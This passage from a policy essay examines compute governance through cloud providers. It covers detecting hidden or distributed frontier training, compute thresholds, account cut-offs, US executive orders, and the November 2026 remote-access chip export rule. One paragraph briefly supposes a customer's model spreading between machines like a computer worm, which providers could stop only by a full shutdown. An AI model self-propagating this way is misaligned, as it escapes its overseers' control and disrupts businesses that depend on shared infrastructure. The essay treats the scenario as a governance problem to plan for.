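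Seferis and Fist report no experiments. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that all of them verify their customers' identities, and that they share the results. They say the procedure would fail if the separate parts of a training run exchanged almost no data. When they wrote, the available demonstrations had reduced this communication about 500-fold, using models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist argue that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave enough traffic to notice at frontier scale, but they give no supporting figures.

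Distributed training has since advanced. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the largest published run using the leading family of methods trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. The run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is still only about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments to estimate what a determined, well-funded developer could do with hardware in clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule.

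Whether hidden or divided training can be detected depends heavily on scale. Matching a run of 10²⁵ operations in an ordinary data center by dividing the work among small clusters would take about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of training in one place. For 10²⁶ operations, the hardware would cost $3.8 billion. The model would also be weaker than that number of operations suggests, because small clusters force the developer to train a smaller model for too long. Rahman estimates that efficient training in one data center could produce an equally good model with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

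These figures are uncertain, since Rahman extrapolates from experiments with models up to 300 times smaller and allows the developer up to two years. They also cover only hardware the developer buys, so they don't measure whether cloud providers would notice hidden training. But they do show that a developer with enough money could avoid the cloud, and then no duty on providers would help. The countermeasures Rahman considers most effective are tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, limiting the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters, and ordinary intelligence work. Most of these are outside a provider's control. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic is probably ineffective. A cloud provider is better placed than an internet monitor because it knows which machines each customer has rented and can measure the data going in and out of them.

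### Whether training size still picks out the right customers

All these methods look for large training runs, on the assumption that the largest runs produce the most capable models. In 2024, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations was just above the models of the day. Heim and colleagues expected the next generation to exceed it by a wide margin, but many frontier models have not. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5.

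A developer does not need to hide or divide a training run that is already below the threshold. The ten-provider argument also does not apply to such a run, because it assumes that new models need ten times the threshold.

Better training methods explain much of this. Seferis and Fist use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, or roughly 1,400 H100s running for 90 days. The models that can be trained below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year.

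Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe in *Position* how a model can become more capable without further training if it gets more computing time for each answer, better tools, or access to restricted data. In one of their examples, a small open model matched larger reasoning models after researchers found a better way to combine many of its attempts at a problem. A regulator could have learned little about what that system could do from the size of the original training run.

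Goemans and colleagues want governments to keep rules for individual models and add others, including rules for AI developers and for the cloud services that run AI. A cloud provider might, for instance, look for unusual surges in inference and combine that evidence with customer information and automated content checks. They caution that harmful uses may not need enough computing to stand out, and that nobody has yet studied in depth whether such monitoring is legally, technically and commercially feasible. Content checks would also go beyond what Heim and colleagues consider acceptable, unless confidential computing could hide the content from the provider.

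Heim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They recommended that governments constantly re-evaluate the threshold as training becomes more efficient and combine it with other indicators. The indicators they suggested for training were the type of data, the model's design and the training method, and those for deployment were the scale of use, access to the outside world and the ability to act with little supervision.

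This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves less for the provider to do. The scale of use is the only one of these indicators that is easy to see from outside. Most of the others would require access to code or data, or the customer's cooperation. Lowering the threshold is simpler, but each reduction would cover more customers.

A customer's total computing use is still informative, even if the size of its largest run is not. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 34% utilization, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Anthropic's providers could easily recognize it as a frontier developer, whatever the size of any single run. A rule based on total use would also cover companies that only run models for others or recommend videos, but providers could identify these companies by asking them what they do. Such a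 rule would fit the company-level oversight that Goemans and colleagues propose. A regulator could use it to identify which companies to question, but not which of their models is dangerous.

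## Cutting off access, and the US rules that followed

Identifying developers that break the rules does little good unless someone can stop them. A court case may take years, but a compute provider can withhold its machines or switch them off at any time. "Governing Through the Cloud" describes ways to use that power before, during and after a training run.

Before a run, the provider could withhold the chips until the developer proves it has notified the government or obtained any approval the law requires. During a run, it could slow the job while someone investigates a warning sign, or pause a run that has used more computing than its approval allows. If the developer turns out to have broken the law or its contract, the provider could close the account and report the developer to the authorities.

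The check before a run seems the most practical. The size of the order triggers it, so the provider doesn't have to work out what the customer is running, and a mistake only delays the start. Pausing a run depends on methods that sometimes misjudge a job, and a mistake leaves thousands of rented chips idle. But a customer could get past the check before a run by claiming to want the chips for something else, so Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep monitoring large customers that say they aren't training models.

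"Governing Through the Cloud" rates cutting off an account as "highly feasible", because providers control their hardware both physically and through management software, and already close accounts when they need to. In 2024, providers could not block one model and leave the customer's other work running unless they read code or data. A provider might see that a customer is using 5,000 chips for inference, but not which model the chips are running.

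If one of the customer's models began to spread from machine to machine like a computer worm, the only sure way to stop it would be to shut down everything the customer runs on the provider's machines, including services other businesses depend on. A regulator would hesitate to order that except in an emergency. Confidential computing might eventually offer a narrower option, if each machine could prove it had loaded an approved model and the provider refused to run any other.

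Providers could do some of this without a new law, by writing safety conditions into their terms of service. Heim and colleagues welcome such self-regulation, but if only one provider enforced strict terms, it would risk losing its largest customers to a competitor.

For enforcement on the government's behalf, they say three things have to be in place:

1. formal rules on when a developer may use computing at a given scale;
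2. formal channels of communication between providers and regulators;
3. a clear division of roles and authority between government and industry.

Without the first, a provider would have to decide for itself which AI projects are too dangerous. "Governing Through the Cloud" also calls for a process for appeal and corrective action, but doesn't specify who would hear an appeal or how quickly. Speed would matter because a developer that wins its appeal after three months may already have fallen behind its competitors.

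### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed customer checks

The United States had none of these arrangements when "Governing Through the Cloud" used it as a case study. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on two laws. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from American industry, developers had to report large training runs, how they protected their weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, cloud providers would have to report foreign customers that trained a frontier model.

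The reporting threshold for a cluster with fast links between its machines was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 101,000 H100 chips at their peak speed with 16-bit numbers. A much smaller cluster of about 38,000 H100s could complete a reportable training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues noted that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training, but thought it would still identify the most important companies.

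In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the part about foreign customers. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programs, verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and report foreign customers' large AI training runs. The government could also order a provider to restrict an account, or all accounts from a particular country, but only to counter foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking.

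Heim and colleagues thought these rules laid useful groundwork but left large gaps. Providers had no duties concerning American developers, whose models might be just as dangerous. Nobody had to check what developers reported about their computing use, biological training data or safety tests. And nothing explicitly required a provider to stop a customer's training run, foreign or American, because the finished model might be dangerous.

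Closing these gaps would probably take new legislation. The emergency powers law does not cover American customers, and continuing to use it means keeping a national emergency in force indefinitely, which critics could call overreach. The Defense Production Act supports surveys of industry but not a permanent system of checks. "Governing Through the Cloud" suggested a central office for AI risk in the Commerce Department, which already housed the government's technical standards agency and its export control bureau.

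### Objections to checking every foreign customer

The plan to verify all foreign customers was older than the concern about AI training. It came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. In 2023, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives who advise the president, criticized the plan. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee argued that it would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy, and make American cloud companies less competitive.

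The first objection is persuasive, because a hacker needs only a few servers and can rent them under a stolen identity. The competitive harm is also plausible, since a small foreign business that has to send identity documents to an American provider may choose a non-American one instead.

Heim and colleagues don't defend the wider checks. Their frontier-only scheme largely addresses the complaints about burden and privacy, because it covers few customers and nearly all of them are companies. It addresses the complaint about competitiveness less well, because those few customers are also the most valuable ones to lose.

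### Rules that never took effect

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had not finalized its customer identification rule by then. The revocation removed the legal basis for the order's AI reporting duties, but the 2021 order still authorized the identity checks.

A week earlier, the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) through the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced chips and restricted exports of certain advanced models' weights.

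Cloud providers would have had some responsibility for what their customers did with such weights. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a provider could in some cases be liable for aiding an export violation, and that it should then ask whether the customer plans to export the model and, if necessary, apply for a license. Such a check resembles the customer declarations that Heim and colleagues propose, though its purpose was to control exports.

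Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply. That month, amid protests from industry and US allies, the bureau announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China brought back customer checks in a narrower form (Federal Register, 2026). As one condition for a license, the company receiving the chips had to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. This put the duty on the recipient rather than on an American cloud company.

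The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Egan and Heim had described the gap it addressed in 2023: Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

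### The rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap by regulating the chips instead of the cloud service. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The license requirement does not depend on where the data center is, so a Malaysian data center with a large Chinese customer is covered.

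Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed but halves the bits, so the TPP is the same. A provider therefore doesn't have to know or guess the number format, as it does when counting operations.

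The limit is low by the standards of 2023. At 34% utilization, 760 H100s perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. But training has become much more efficient, and on the estimate that Seferis and Fist use, about six months of training on these chips could now produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023. A company just below the limit could therefore train a fairly capable model, though not one close to the frontier of 2026.

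The rule places several duties on data centers and the companies that supply them:

- They must investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.
- A data center that starts supplying computing above the limit after it has bought its chips needs a license, even if the original sale was legal.
- A data center that was already doing so must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

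The bureau decides license applications case by case. It now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

Because the main limit depends on the computing power supplied, a provider can apply it from billing records. The provider doesn't need to distinguish training from inference, and disguising a job doesn't help the customer. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, which are also trained and run on AI accelerators. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. To catch this, the data center operator would have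 to classify workloads, and the tests of hidden training described earlier did not cover distinguishing recommenders from language models.

A company might also get around the limit by dividing the computing among data centers. The rule counts "linked" data centers together, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so a company could perhaps stay below the limit by using several unconnected sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need about 50 of them, which is much harder to arrange than the ten or so providers in Heim and colleagues' example. Smaller runs would need fewer sites.

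### Early reactions and origins

The first legal analyses focused on compliance. Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for many industries. It identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key subjects for public comment, which is open until January 19, 2027. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese companies from the rest. It also calls the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", which is understandable because data centers had relied for years on the bureau's view that renting out computing power was not an export.

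The rule partly closes the gap that Egan and Heim described, but this does not show that they or their later paper influenced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

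The table compares the rule with the 2024 proposals.

| | Heim and colleagues' proposal | Executive Order 14110 and the proposed KYC rule | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers that can host frontier AI, and their largest customers, foreign or domestic | US cloud providers, their foreign resellers and their foreign customers | Overseas data centers, their chip suppliers, and customers based in China and other listed places |
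| What triggers a duty | Computing use at frontier scale | Any foreign customer, for identity checks; a foreign training run above 10²⁶ operations, for reports | Supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s |
| What the provider must do | Secure systems, keep records, verify and sometimes cut off access | Verify identities, report large runs and restrict some accounts if ordered | Investigate ownership, and get a license or stay below the limit |
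| Purpose | Enforcing rules on frontier AI | Countering hackers and monitoring foreign AI development | Keeping advanced computing from military and intelligence use by rival countries |

The KYC rule proposed in 2024 would have let the government restrict accounts only to counter malicious hacking. The 2026 rule has no such condition, so the government can refuse a license even if the customer has no record of hacking. But this power depends on where the customer is based, not on its safety practices, so it doesn't apply to an American developer that trains a dangerous model. The rule also seems to leave out Chinese companies that rent from data centers inside the United States, since its summary describes a restriction on overseas data centers. The 2024 proposal would have covered those companies.

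### Customers who move abroad

Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, customers and providers may move to places with looser rules. Large providers already have data centers around the world, and a developer can use them from anywhere. That country would then lose business as well as oversight, and the riskiest projects would be the most likely to leave. They don't estimate how many customers would go, and they call for research on the question.

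Chinese companies' use of third-country data centers, which prompted the 2026 rule, shows that AI work can move across borders when the incentive is strong. It is weaker evidence of how oversight would affect developers, because those companies were avoiding a ban on buying chips. A developer that only had to prove its identity and declare its training runs would have much less reason to leave.

Privacy law is another obstacle. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. It could also rule against an American law that made providers report on European customers. The EU's data protection rules mainly cover people, so reports about companies should raise fewer problems, although checks on beneficial owners would still involve individuals.

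Governments also have reasons to distrust one another. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges its companies to help the state's intelligence services, and in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. To address this distrust, Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would share some of the information with the US government. The 2026 rule mostly avoids the problem with allies, because few of the customers it targets are European.

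"Governing Through the Cloud" suggests that a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering, could support lasting cooperation by helping governments share information and coordinate enforcement. The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since most governments want to stop organized crime but some may see loose AI rules as a way to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Countries building their own computing capacity, such as India, Britain and Japan, may also be less interested in common rules.

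Heim and colleagues therefore consider a "club" in which countries get advanced chips only if they adopt the oversight standards. The United States and its allies control the manufacture of these chips, so they could refuse to supply outsiders. Heim and colleagues warn that such a club might damage the American chip industry and would work only while its members kept their lead.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to testing this idea, since it too would have made a country's access to chips depend on its standing with Washington. Its failure suggests that allies will resist a worldwide system designed by one government. The 2026 rule is narrower but uses the same leverage. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status under US export controls.

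Such threats may get foreign governments to help keep chips from Chinese companies, but they don't create shared safety standards or an institution in which other countries have a say. They also give those countries a reason to buy chips elsewhere when they can.
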